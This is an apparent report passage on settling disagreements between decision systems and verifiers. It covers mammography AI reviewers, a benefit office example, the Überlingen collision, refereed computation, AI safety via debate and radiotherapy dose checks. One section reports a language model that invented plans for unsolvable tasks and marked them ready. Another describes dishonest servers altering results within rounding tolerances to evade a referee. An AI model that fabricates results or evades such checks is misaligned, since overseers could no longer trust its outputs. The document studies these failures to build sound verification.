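Whether that is good enough depends on how many alarms are false. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with an error correlation of 0.3, the office escalates 1,008 cases, of which 254 are real errors and 754 are false alarms. If its caseworkers are right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds, they correct about 190 wrong decisions and overturn about 189 right ones. The office pays for 1,008 reviews and ends up with almost as many wrong decisions as before.

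If the caseworkers are right 90 per cent of the time, they correct 229 wrong decisions and overturn 75 right ones, a net gain of about 150. To break even, they must be right 75 per cent of the time, because 75 per cent of the disagreements are false alarms and a caseworker who always sided with the primary system would be right that often. A verifier that raises more false alarms therefore needs more accurate caseworkers as well as more of them.

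The same arithmetic shows why an arbitrator might reasonably lean towards dismissing alarms. Suppose the caseworkers change a decision only when the evidence is clear, so that they correct just half of the errors but spoil only 2 per cent of the right decisions. They correct 127 and spoil 15, a gain of 112, which is far more than the even-handed caseworkers gained at 75 per cent. But another 127 people keep a wrong decision after a human has reviewed it. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. A missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall, which is a reason to accept more false alarms than the count alone would justify.

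### Adding AI to two human readers

Two studies published in 2026 kept both human readers and used AI only to flag additional cases. They followed women through live screening, so the reviewers' decisions had real consequences.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Routine reading and arbitration took place without the AI's output. If the AI recommended recall but the routine decision was not to recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marks visible. The study team had told them to recall women with subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones.

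*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women in Germany. Cases that the AI gave its highest risk score went to the same consensus meeting as cases that either radiologist flagged. The two radiologists and a programme director attended the meeting, where they could all see the AI's result.

| | GEMINI | Lehnen and colleagues |
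|---|---|---|
| Cancers found without the AI | 106 | 105 |
| Extra cases reviewed because of the AI | 1,345 | 861 |
| Extra women recalled | 55 | 149 |
| Extra cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Extra reviews per extra cancer | 122 | 86 |

Human reviewers can therefore recognise some cancers that two colleagues have missed, once an AI flags them. In Scotland, ordinary arbitration had also missed four of the 11 extra cancers. But neither study had followed the women long enough to count the correct alarms that reviewers dismissed. The Scottish reviewers dismissed 1,290 alarms, and some of those women may turn out to have cancer. The London study could count such mistakes only because it used old images.

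Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. All nine of the extra invasive cancers in Germany were of a type that tends to grow slowly, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some may never have caused harm. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type, which is a good reason not to let it replace them.

A Swedish trial hints at how many true warnings such panels dismiss. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports results from ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI read mammograms from 54,991 women. Panels recalled 14.2 per cent of the women whom one radiologist alone had flagged, but only 4.6 per cent of those whom the AI alone had flagged. Among the women recalled, 3.4 per cent of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22 per cent of those flagged by the AI.

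For every 1,000 women flagged by a single radiologist, the panels therefore recalled 142 and found about 5 cancers. For every 1,000 flagged by the AI alone, they recalled 46 and found about 10. The gap was smaller for invasive cancers, which were found in 3.07 per cent of women recalled after a radiologist's flag and 13 per cent of those recalled after an AI flag, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

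The panels seem to have demanded stronger evidence before recalling a woman flagged by the AI than one flagged by a colleague, but the figures don't prove this. If the AI's flags were a mixture of obvious cancers and obvious mistakes, a panel that treated both sources alike would also have recalled few of the women the AI flagged and found cancer in many of those it recalled. Only follow-up of the women who were not recalled can distinguish the two explanations.

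### What to show the reviewer, and when

An office can ask its caseworker to judge a case before seeing either system's answer. The London study partly did this. Each pair looked at the current and earlier mammograms first, and then saw the human reader's opinion and the AI's marks together. This keeps either answer from shaping the first impression, but it may also make that impression harder to change. None of these studies randomly varied the order, so the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

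The argument for judging first is stronger in a benefit office. A caseworker who calculates the baker's award from the payslip has a third figure to compare with €300 and €340. A caseworker who gets €300 should still have to explain the verifier's €340 before closing the case. The extra calculation takes time, but only for disputed cases.

Sossavi and colleagues did test whether to name the source. For a random half of the cases, they told the second reader whether the first had been a person or the AI. They displayed all marks as identical boxes so that the second reader couldn't guess. Disclosure led the second reader to correct a mistake in 19.1 per cent of cases, up from 13.6 per cent without it. Both percentages are of all cases, including those with nothing to correct.

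Second readers were also more willing to overrule the AI than to overrule their colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made the first reading. Most of this difference came from second readers removing the AI's false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower after an AI reading (80.8 per cent) than after a human one (85.0 per cent), because the AI's first readings contained many more false alarms.

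Automation bias would have produced the opposite result, with readers accepting the AI's mistakes more readily. One likely reason it didn't appear is that the researchers had given the second readers a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so readers who saw the label "AI" knew what to look for. The second readers dismissed 13 correct AI warnings, seven with the source disclosed and six without. That gives no sign that disclosure caused the dismissals, but 13 cases are too few to rule it out. The sample also contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. Both differences may have affected how they treated alarms.

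For two machines, the equivalent of disclosure would be to tell the caseworker which system produced each figure and what mistakes each system tends to make. Calling one system "the decision" and the other "the check" would be a poor way to do this, because it suggests which one the caseworker should favor.

A label helps only with mistakes the reviewer can recognise. The Strasbourg radiologists corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, 46 per cent about small ones, and only 21 per cent about harmless lumps.

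Giving reasons might help with the rest. The London arbitrators wanted the AI to show what kind of abnormality it had found and how confident it was about each box, but Warren and colleagues did not test this. However, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites research suggesting that explanations can make an AI's output seem better justified than it is.

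That risk is smaller when the reviewer can check the reason directly. If the verifier reports only "€340", a caseworker who misreads the payslip as the primary system did will probably dismiss it. If it reports "€1,000 for five weeks, converted to €866.67 a month", the caseworker can confirm this from the dates. A radiologist shown a box around a shadow on a mammogram has no reason to check in this way, even if the box comes with a confidence score.

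### One reviewer or several

Screening programmes often have a group settle disagreements. According to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, a study led by Nuala Healy of Cambridge University Hospitals found that consensus review reduced recalls without affecting the number of cancers detected. But the study compared consensus review with no consensus review, so it doesn't show that three reviewers do better than one. The London study doesn't show this either, because it used pairs throughout.

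The extra work that a larger group creates is clearer. De Vries and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. This would have reduced the number of human readings by 31 per cent if one person reviewed each of the AI's extra alarms, 25 per cent with two people and 19 per cent with three. Adding the second and third reviewers would have removed more than a third of the saving.

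It also matters who sits on the panel. In Germany's national programme, the consensus meeting includes both original readers and at least one head radiologist, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. When only the AI has flagged an image, both readers have already judged it normal and may be reluctant to reverse themselves. Their knowledge of the case saves time, but for a benefit office that can afford only one reviewer, a caseworker with no earlier part in the claim is the safer choice.

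Adding reviewers with the same training helps only up to a limit, as Kohli found for panels of language models. By that formula, two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A caseworker and a payroll specialist would probably make a better pair than two caseworkers.

### When alarms exceed capacity

Suppose a comparator reports 50 disagreements every working day, and an office has five caseworkers who can each settle nine. The office settles 45 cases a day, and five are left over. Nobody would notice much in the first week. If the caseworkers take cases in the order they arrive, the queue grows like this:

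| Working days since the start | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | about 2 days |
| 60 | 300 | about 7 days |
| 120 | 600 | about 13 days |
| 250 | 1,250 | about 28 days |

If a sixth caseworker joined after 120 days, capacity would rise to 54 cases a day, but clearing the backlog would take another 150 days. Matching capacity to the average of 50 cases a day wouldn't be enough in practice, because the number of alarms varies. Caseworkers who run out of cases on a quiet day can't use the spare hours to settle cases that arrive on a later, busier day.

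Taking urgent cases first protects the people with the most to lose, but it doesn't shorten the queue. The five cases left over each day would always be the least urgent, and some might never reach a caseworker. The office therefore needs a deadline after which a case either moves up the queue or is settled by a fixed rule.

The first London centre originally had 891 cases for arbitrators to review, compared with 2,158 in the AI arm. If it had employed just enough arbitrators for the original caseload, it would have had nobody to review the other 1,267.

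An overloaded office will be tempted to review cases faster, since spending a tenth less time on each would raise its capacity from 45 to 50. A quick review can still be careful. In Scotland, the reviewers settled 63 per cent of the AI's extra alarms within 30 seconds, often because comparison with an earlier mammogram showed no notable change. They recalled seven women after these quick reviews, three of whom had cancer. There were more recalls after longer reviews, probably because difficult cases take longer, so this pattern doesn't show what would happen if reviewers had to hurry.

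Raising the threshold is usually the better remedy. De Vries and colleagues calculated the effect of requiring more certainty before the AI raised an alarm. Extra reviews would have fallen from 1,345 to 896, and the reviewers would still have found 10 of the 11 extra cancers, or about one for every 90 reviews. They found only one more cancer in the other 449 reviews. Whether to do those 449 reviews depends on what else the reviewers could do with the time. An office can make the same comparison by recording the size of each disagreement and the caseworker's ruling.

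Another option is to involve people only when the AI is uncertain. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study that tested this approach on more than 40,000 past examinations. It reduced the radiologists' workload by 38 per cent without changing the number of recalls or cancers detected. For independent verification, however, relying on the primary system's own confidence is risky, because a system can misread a payslip without reporting any uncertainty.

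### Should every disagreement go to a second doctor?

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a general rule for such disputes in medicine, which they call the "rule of disagreement". It applies when a doctor makes a diagnosis and then consults an AI. If the AI agrees, the doctor needs to do nothing more, but if it contradicts the diagnosis, the doctor must ask another doctor for a second opinion.

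The argument starts with a disagreement between two doctors. Because they have comparable expertise, the disagreement should make the first doctor less confident. The two can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they decide they need more evidence. The doctor in charge can justify the final diagnosis and take responsibility for it.

An AI can't take part in such an exchange. It may be very accurate, but it doesn't give reasons as a colleague does, or change its answer when the doctor offers a good argument. Kempt and Nagel accept that software can show which features influenced an AI's answer, but hold that the doctor still has to interpret them. The doctor therefore can't responsibly adopt the AI's diagnosis or easily justify ignoring it. They compare the situation to getting a conflicting diagnosis from a colleague who dies before explaining it. However good the colleague's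 record, the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the diagnosis, because nobody could answer for it.

Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that the rule gives up some of the time AI could save and requires a second doctor to be available. Where there are no doctors at all, they think the need for care outweighs the concern about responsibility. They also worry that doctors will look at the AI's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they suggest remedies from professional ethics and technical design, such as a system that responds only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

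Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A doctor and an AI may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and the doctor can't tell which because the AI's reasoning is hidden. They argue that if a second doctor is needed when the AI disagrees without explanation, one is also needed when it agrees without explanation. The rule would then require a second doctor in every case, and using AI would take more time than it saved.

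Two systems can agree on a wrong answer, but disagreements still deserve more review than agreements. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the primary system is wrong in about 25 per cent of the disagreements and 2.7 per cent of the agreements. An hour spent reviewing disagreements therefore finds about nine times as many errors as an hour spent reviewing agreements. Reviewing every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements also checks for shared errors, and still takes less time than reviewing every decision.

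Pozzi and colleagues raise more practical problems, using the example of a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to wait and monitor the patient. Finding a second doctor could delay urgent treatment. The second doctor also has biases and might recommend a third course of action.

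They add that resolving a disagreement needn't mean choosing one of the two original answers. After seeing the AI's recommendation, the doctor might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. This is a good point about treatment, where several options may be reasonable. It applies less to the baker's award, because the law allows only one correct amount and splitting the difference at €320 would certainly be wrong.

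The London results also suggest that a second doctor with the same training will often miss what the first one missed, and may then dismiss a true warning in good faith. The rule would still make it clear who is responsible, which was its main purpose, but it would not catch many of the faint cancers that only the AI had flagged. New evidence could help more than another opinion, such as a different kind of scan for a woman with a doubtful mammogram, or a bank statement for the baker. Warren and colleagues mention additional imaging as one possibility. They also suggest that a programme could recall the woman without arbitration when the AI is very confident.

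## How can a disagreement be settled by a rule instead of a person?

An office with more disagreements than its caseworkers can review needs a rule for the rest, and so does any system that must act within seconds. A resolution rule takes almost no effort to apply and treats identical cases identically. But nobody rechecks the payslip, so whoever writes the rule has to rely on what the office knows beforehand, mainly how often each system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

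### Letting one system always win

The simplest rule is to always accept the same system's answer. In the earlier example of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, the primary system has an error rate of 5 per cent, the verifier has an error rate of 10 per cent, and their errors are uncorrelated. The two systems disagree in 1,400 cases, and the primary system is right in 950 of these, or about 68 per cent.

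If the primary system won every disagreement, the office would make the same 500 errors as it would with no verifier, while paying for one whose answers never change a decision. Letting the verifier win would be worse, with 1,000 errors.

A better rule also considers which answer each system gave. The 68 per cent figure applies to both kinds of disagreement only if half the claimants are eligible and each system errs equally often on eligible and ineligible people. Suppose instead that 9,000 of the 10,000 claimants are eligible. The primary system refuses and the verifier accepts in 500 cases. Of those claimants, 405 are eligible, so the primary system is right only 19 per cent of the time. In the 900 cases where the primary system accepts and the verifier refuses, the primary system is right 95 per cent of the time.

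An office that paid the claimant in both situations would be wrong in 140 of the 1,400 disagreements, compared with 450 if it always followed the primary system. Adding the 50 shared errors gives 190 errors instead of 500, without any caseworker looking at a file. The verifier is useful under this rule, although it is still less accurate than the primary system.

### Weighing the harms

Counting errors treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad. To allow for a difference, let q be the probability that the claimant is eligible, given both systems' answers. Let a be the harm of paying someone who is ineligible, and b the harm of refusing someone who is eligible. The expected loss of an action is the harm it would do if it were wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong:

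- paying: (1 − q) × a
- refusing: q × b

Paying is the better choice when (1 − q) × a is less than q × b. Rearranging gives the cut-off:

pay if q > a / (a + b)

In the earlier case where half the claimants are eligible, q is about 32 per cent if the primary system refuses and the verifier accepts, and about 68 per cent if the primary system accepts and the verifier refuses. When both mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50 per cent, so the office should follow the primary system in both cases.

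Now suppose a wrong payment costs €300, while a wrong refusal does €900 of harm because the claimant falls behind with the rent. The cut-off is 300 / 1,200, or 25 per cent. Both probabilities are above it, so the office should pay whenever either system finds the claimant eligible. The table shows the results for the 1,400 disagreements.

| Rule for disagreements | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Loss if both mistakes cost €300 | Loss if a wrong refusal costs €900 |
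|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary system wins | 225 | 225 | €135,000 | €270,000 |
| Verifier wins | 475 | 475 | €285,000 | €570,000 |
| Always pay | 0 | 700 | €210,000 | €210,000 |
| Always refuse | 700 | 0 | €210,000 | €630,000 |

Always paying makes 250 more mistakes than following the primary system but does €60,000 less harm. It is the better rule when a wrong refusal is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a wrong payment, because the primary system is right 2.1 times as often as the verifier when they disagree. If the error correlation is 0.3, that ratio rises to about 3, and the two rules would do almost equal harm with a wrong payment at €300 and a wrong refusal at €900. An office that wrongly assumed the errors were unrelated would therefore switch to always paying at too low a ratio.

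Deciding how bad a wrong refusal is takes more thought than the arithmetic. A simpler rule doesn't remove the need for that decision. Always following the primary system makes sense only if neither mistake is more than 2.1 times as bad as the other.

The office can use the same calculation to decide when a rule should replace a caseworker. With the unequal harms, a rule of always paying loses an average of €150 per disagreement. A caseworker who is right 90 per cent of the time would reduce that to €80, made up of €60 in losses and €20 for the review, so the office should use a caseworker if one is available.

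The rule can be cheaper than a review when the sum is small. If a wrong choice costs exactly the amount in dispute, following the primary system loses 32 per cent of that amount on average. That is less than the €20 cost of a review for any dispute under about €62, including the baker's €40 dispute. However, the baker loses the whole €40 each time the primary system makes this mistake.

### Safe defaults

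A safe default postpones the choice between two conflicting answers. For example, a railway signal that turns red when its two programs disagree delays a train but doesn't endanger it. This works because stopping is almost always safe and because somebody will find out what went wrong before the train moves on, which keeps the default from becoming the final decision.

When the dispute is about whether someone qualifies at all, paying nothing has the same effect on the claimant as a refusal, though it may look cautious to the office, and the claimant bears the harm of the dispute. The office should instead use the expected-loss calculation, but count only the harm done while the dispute is open. For example, a week's wrong payment is usually easier to put right than an eviction.

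### Gathering more data

Another rule is to withhold the decision and ask for the missing fact. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) tested this with software that sets up sensors in machines. A small language model read a written requirement and proposed which quantity a sensor should measure and whether its readings should count as positive or negative. A wrong sign can make a control system amplify a movement it should damp. A separate program with fixed rules released the plan only if both the quantity and the sign followed from the requirement.

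The model received 22 tasks that couldn't be solved from the information in the text. In 21 of them, it made up a plan and marked it ready, and the outside program rejected all 21. None of the 83 plans the program released in the main test was wrong, but İşcan later found one wrong plan among 146 released on other tasks.

When the text left a fact open, the program could ask the user one question, which helped if the user knew the answer. When İşcan supplied wrong answers, the program released the resulting plan in 169 of 431 trials, or 39 per cent. It could reject a wrong answer only if the original text contradicted it, and it asked only about facts the text left open.

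A benefit office would have the same difficulty if it asked the baker, "Is €1,000 your monthly pay?" A baker who had misunderstood the payslip would say yes, and both systems could agree on €300. The dates on the payslip or a bank statement would be better, because the office could check them against the baker's answer. New data settles a dispute best when it comes from a source that neither system has used and arrives before the delay does much harm. The rule also needs a limit, such as one request and a five-day wait, and a default to apply if the dispute is still unsettled after that.

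### Asking a third system

A third system can break the tie when the first two disagree. If it is expensive to run, the office can limit it to the 1,400 disagreements. If the third system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its errors are unrelated to the others', it will choose the wrong answer 140 times. Adding the 50 errors that the first two systems share brings the total to 190 errors.

This total is the same as in the example where nine-tenths of the claimants were eligible. Knowing that nine claimants in ten are eligible is as informative as having a third system that is right nine times in ten, and there is no system to pay for. An office should therefore check its past decisions for the share of eligible claimants before it buys another system.

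Correlated errors weaken the vote, as the panels of language models showed. Unequal accuracy can also weaken it, even when errors are unrelated. If the primary system were wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the other two in 10 per cent each, a majority vote would make 118 errors in 10,000 decisions, compared with 100 for the primary system alone. The two less accurate systems would outvote the primary system more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

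Votes on amounts need a further rule, since three systems may produce three different figures. Taking the middle figure protects against a single large error, but it doesn't help if two systems misread the same payslip.

### The collision over Überlingen

Sometimes the greatest danger is that two people act on different answers, even though either answer would have been safe if both had followed it. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots.

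Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. If two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their computers coordinate, and a recorded voice tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, and maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The German accident investigators (BFU) reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

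| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend; both aircraft begin to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
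| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit, who had no official duties on that flight, had twice pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite, but one condition was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended so evenly that they never met this condition.

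The Tupolev's crew had no clear guidance on which instruction to follow. Their operating manual described controllers' instructions, together with keeping a lookout, as the "most important tool" for avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. It ranked warnings about hitting the ground above TCAS, but gave no clear order of priority between TCAS and a controller.

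Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, were no clearer. They left pilots free to use their judgement and did not cover cases where a controller contradicted TCAS. The Boeing's operator, by contrast, told its crews never to manoeuvre against TCAS.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO has since changed its procedures to give TCAS precedence over controllers.

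The BFU based this recommendation on the situation in which TCAS gives an instruction, not on a finding that TCAS is right more often than controllers. By then, the ordinary methods of keeping aircraft apart have failed and there is no time for discussion. TCAS also coordinates the instructions it gives the two crews, so giving it precedence works only if everyone follows that rule. A pilot who obeys the controller instead makes the other crew's manoeuvre dangerous too.

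Whoever designs a system with two sources of instructions has to decide which one takes precedence before they conflict, and everyone who may act on either source has to know the rule. Issuing a manual isn't enough. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course on TCAS, but they had never practised responding to its instructions in a simulator.

A benefit office has more time, but it can make a similar mistake. If its payments team followed the verifier and its debt recovery team followed the primary system, the baker would receive €340 and then a demand to return €40. It would be better for both teams to use the same figure, whichever system it came from.

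### Finding the step where two calculations part

In one kind of dispute, a rule can determine which side is right without anyone having to trust either. Suppose two computers run the same program on the same data and get different results. At least one of them has made a mistake, and a referee can identify it without repeating the whole calculation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents such a method for customers who rent computing power from companies they don't fully trust. The customer gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer if at least one is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives the method its usual name.

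For example, suppose two systems each add up eight weekly payments of €200, and one gets €1,600 while the other gets €1,650. Both started from zero, so their totals must have first differed at some step. The referee compares their totals after four weeks. Both have €800, so the difference arose later. After six weeks, one has €1,200 and the other €1,250, so it arose in week five or six. After five weeks, both have €1,000, so they first differed when adding €200 to €1,000. The referee does that one addition and rejects the system that got €1,250.

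Each comparison halves the part of the calculation that remains in dispute. Eight steps take three comparisons, and a million steps take about 20, because doubling 1 twenty times gives slightly more than a million. The referee can therefore be a much weaker computer than the ones it is checking.

For a real program, the equivalent of the running total is the computer's entire state, meaning everything in its memory and processor at that moment. The state may be too large to send, so each server sends a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the state. Identical states always give the same hash, and finding two different states with the same hash is practically impossible. Once a server has sent a hash, it can't later substitute a different state.

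Once the search reaches a single step, both servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The referee carries out that step, using only the data the step needs, and compares the result with each server's hash. Canetti and colleagues built a working version for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

Unlike a vote, this method can protect an honest minority. If nine servers give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the referee will still find the step where the nine went wrong. If all ten give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it.

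### Refereeing machine learning

Training a neural network involves a long series of steps, each of which slightly changes the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this work. The referee finds the first training step where two servers' results differ, and then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee then repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If one server used a different operation from the one the customer specified, the referee can see this in the description of the model without repeating the operation.

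Arun and colleagues have each server send many hashes at once instead of using repeated halving. This is quicker because a large model's state takes up many gigabytes, and a server that hasn't saved the state the referee is checking must repeat part of the training to recover it. With 100 hashes in each round, a search through a million steps takes three rounds instead of 20.

Saving more states in advance reduces how much training a server has to repeat in a dispute but requires more storage. With 20 saved states, the server repeats less than 6 per cent of the training, and with 100, less than 1.1 per cent. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the extra states raise the storage needed from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

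The method at least doubles the computation, because at least two servers must each do the whole job. But the alternative, a mathematical proof that a single server ran the program correctly, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, according to Arun and colleagues.

### When honest machines get different numbers

All this assumes that two honest servers get exactly the same result, which often isn't true of neural networks. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the answer. For example, suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

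Graphics chips, which run most neural networks, split a sum into parts and add them in an order that depends on the chip, and the order affects rounding. Two honest servers with different chips would therefore get different hashes, and the referee would wrongly rule against one of them.

Arun and colleagues solve this by forcing every chip to do its additions in the same order. Training a model with 1 billion parameters this way took 67 per cent longer on one type of chip and 374 per cent longer on another with less memory. The method covers only programs that run on a single chip, whereas developers usually train large models on many chips at once.

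*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows the small differences instead. It measures how much the result of each operation normally varies between types of chip, and a server's result can be challenged only if it differs by more than that. The chips can then work at almost full speed, and running a model with 8 billion parameters took only 0.3 per cent longer.

In a dispute, the search narrows to a single operation as before. The referee can then check whether the difference between the two results exceeds the theoretical limit, which is the most that rounding could cause. This check takes little computation, but for language models the limit is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the differences Yao and colleagues measured. In their simulations, a dishonest server that altered its calculations within the theoretical limit changed the final answer in up to 2.4 per cent of attempts, but it never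 succeeded under the measured limits.

To apply the measured limits, however, a small committee repeats the operation and votes, so the method again depends on an honest majority, if only for the last step. Setting the limits also means trading false alarms against missed errors, as radiotherapy departments find when they compare two calculations of a dose. And a result becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set time, so somebody must have a reason to repeat the work.

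### Disputes of judgement

Refereed delegation couldn't have settled the disagreement over the baker's April award. It requires both sides to have agreed on a program, but the primary system and the verifier run different programs by design. The referee would get €300 by repeating the primary system's calculation and €340 by repeating the verifier's. Both systems did their arithmetic correctly but differed over whether five weeks' pay counts as a month's income, which is a question about the benefit rules.

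The method establishes only whether a server ran the agreed program faithfully. If two servers had both run the primary system's program, they would both have returned €300, leaving no disagreement to referee. A verifier built differently can reveal that the program itself is wrong, but that difference also makes its disagreements harder to settle.

An office might need both kinds of check. If a contractor runs the primary system, the office may want proof that the contractor used the approved model. Yao and colleagues point out that customers of outside computing services usually can't tell whether the provider has substituted a smaller, cheaper model.

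Searching for the first difference is useful even without an agreed program. Suppose both systems report their intermediate results in the same order: the period the payslip covers, the monthly income, the deduction and the award. The comparator can then show the caseworker that the systems differ on the first item, where one has "one month" and the other "five weeks". The caseworker still has to decide, but on the much narrower question of which period the payslip covers.

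OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) extends this idea to questions that a person must judge. Two AI agents try to convince a human judge of different answers. The judge may not be able to assess the whole question, but each agent can attack the weakest point in the other's case. The argument should then narrow to simpler claims until it reaches one the judge can decide. In OpenAI's example, the agents disagree about where someone should go on holiday and are soon arguing about how quickly a passport can arrive.

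OpenAI tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of each picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly. In the debate, two agents who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge then identified 88.9 per cent correctly.

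The test favoured the method because the agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them, and because one of them always argued for the truth. In a benefit case, a document may be false and both systems may be wrong. OpenAI also acknowledges that people may be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, or may believe whatever they want to believe.

In a debate, the side that is right wins only if the judge recognises that it is right. Refereed delegation avoids this weakness because the referee can carry out the final step correctly. In the baker's case, a debate would end with the dates on a payslip, which anyone can read. But a debate over whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple may never narrow to a single fact, because the answer depends on how much weight the judge gives to many facts together.

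## How well do independent recalculation and recounting work in practice?

Hospitals use a second program to recalculate radiation doses, and some US election authorities hire another company to recount ballots with its own software. In both fields, people can also find the right answer without either program, by using a radiation detector or reading the paper ballots. They can therefore measure how many errors a second calculation catches.

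### How a second program recalculates a dose

In radiotherapy, a machine aims X-ray beams at a tumour from many angles and shapes the beams with moving metal leaves. Planning software calculates the dose of radiation that each part of the body will absorb. It starts with a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, and converts the brightness of each point into a tissue density. It also uses a beam model, a mathematical description of the particular machine's beam that physicists fit to measurements. The software combines the tissue densities, the beam model and the planned machine settings to calculate a dose for every small cube of the body, typically about 3 millimetres wide.

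To check the result, the hospital exports the scan, the outlines of the tumour and nearby organs, the machine settings and the planned dose to a second program. That program recalculates the dose with its own beam model and often a different method. In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* (Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues, 2023), the planning software approximated how radiation spreads through tissue, while the second program simulated the random paths of individual particles. Such a simulation took about a minute for a head-and-neck plan in *Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

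The two programs may come from different companies, but the hospital usually runs both, so the second is not a verifier in the full sense. The programs also share inputs, so if a doctor outlines the wrong area as the tumour, both will calculate the dose to that area. Their beam models can also come from the same measurements. In Wegener and colleagues' study, the supplier of the second program built its beam model from the hospital's measurements. The researchers would ideally have a separate set of measurements for each program, because one bad set could distort both calculations in the same way.

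### The tolerance, and what a physicist does about a larger difference

Task Group 219 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) published guidelines for these checks in 2021. *Towards implementation of independent calculation-based dose verification in proton therapy* (Chatchumnan, Vimolnoch and colleagues, 2025) summarises the guidelines' limits for X-ray treatment. With all beams added together, the suggested limit on the dose difference is 3 per cent in uniform tissue and 5 per cent where densities vary, as they do around the lungs. If the planning software gives 2.20 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) at a point in the tumour and the second program gives 2.12, the difference is 3.6 per cent. A physicist would investigate that difference in uniform tissue but not in tissue of varying density.

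Task Group 219 also set a limit for comparing the whole pattern of doses. In this comparison, called gamma analysis, a point passes if the two calculations give nearly the same dose there or a very short distance away. With tolerances of 3 per cent for dose and 2 millimetres for distance, a physicist should act if fewer than 88 to 90 per cent of points pass.

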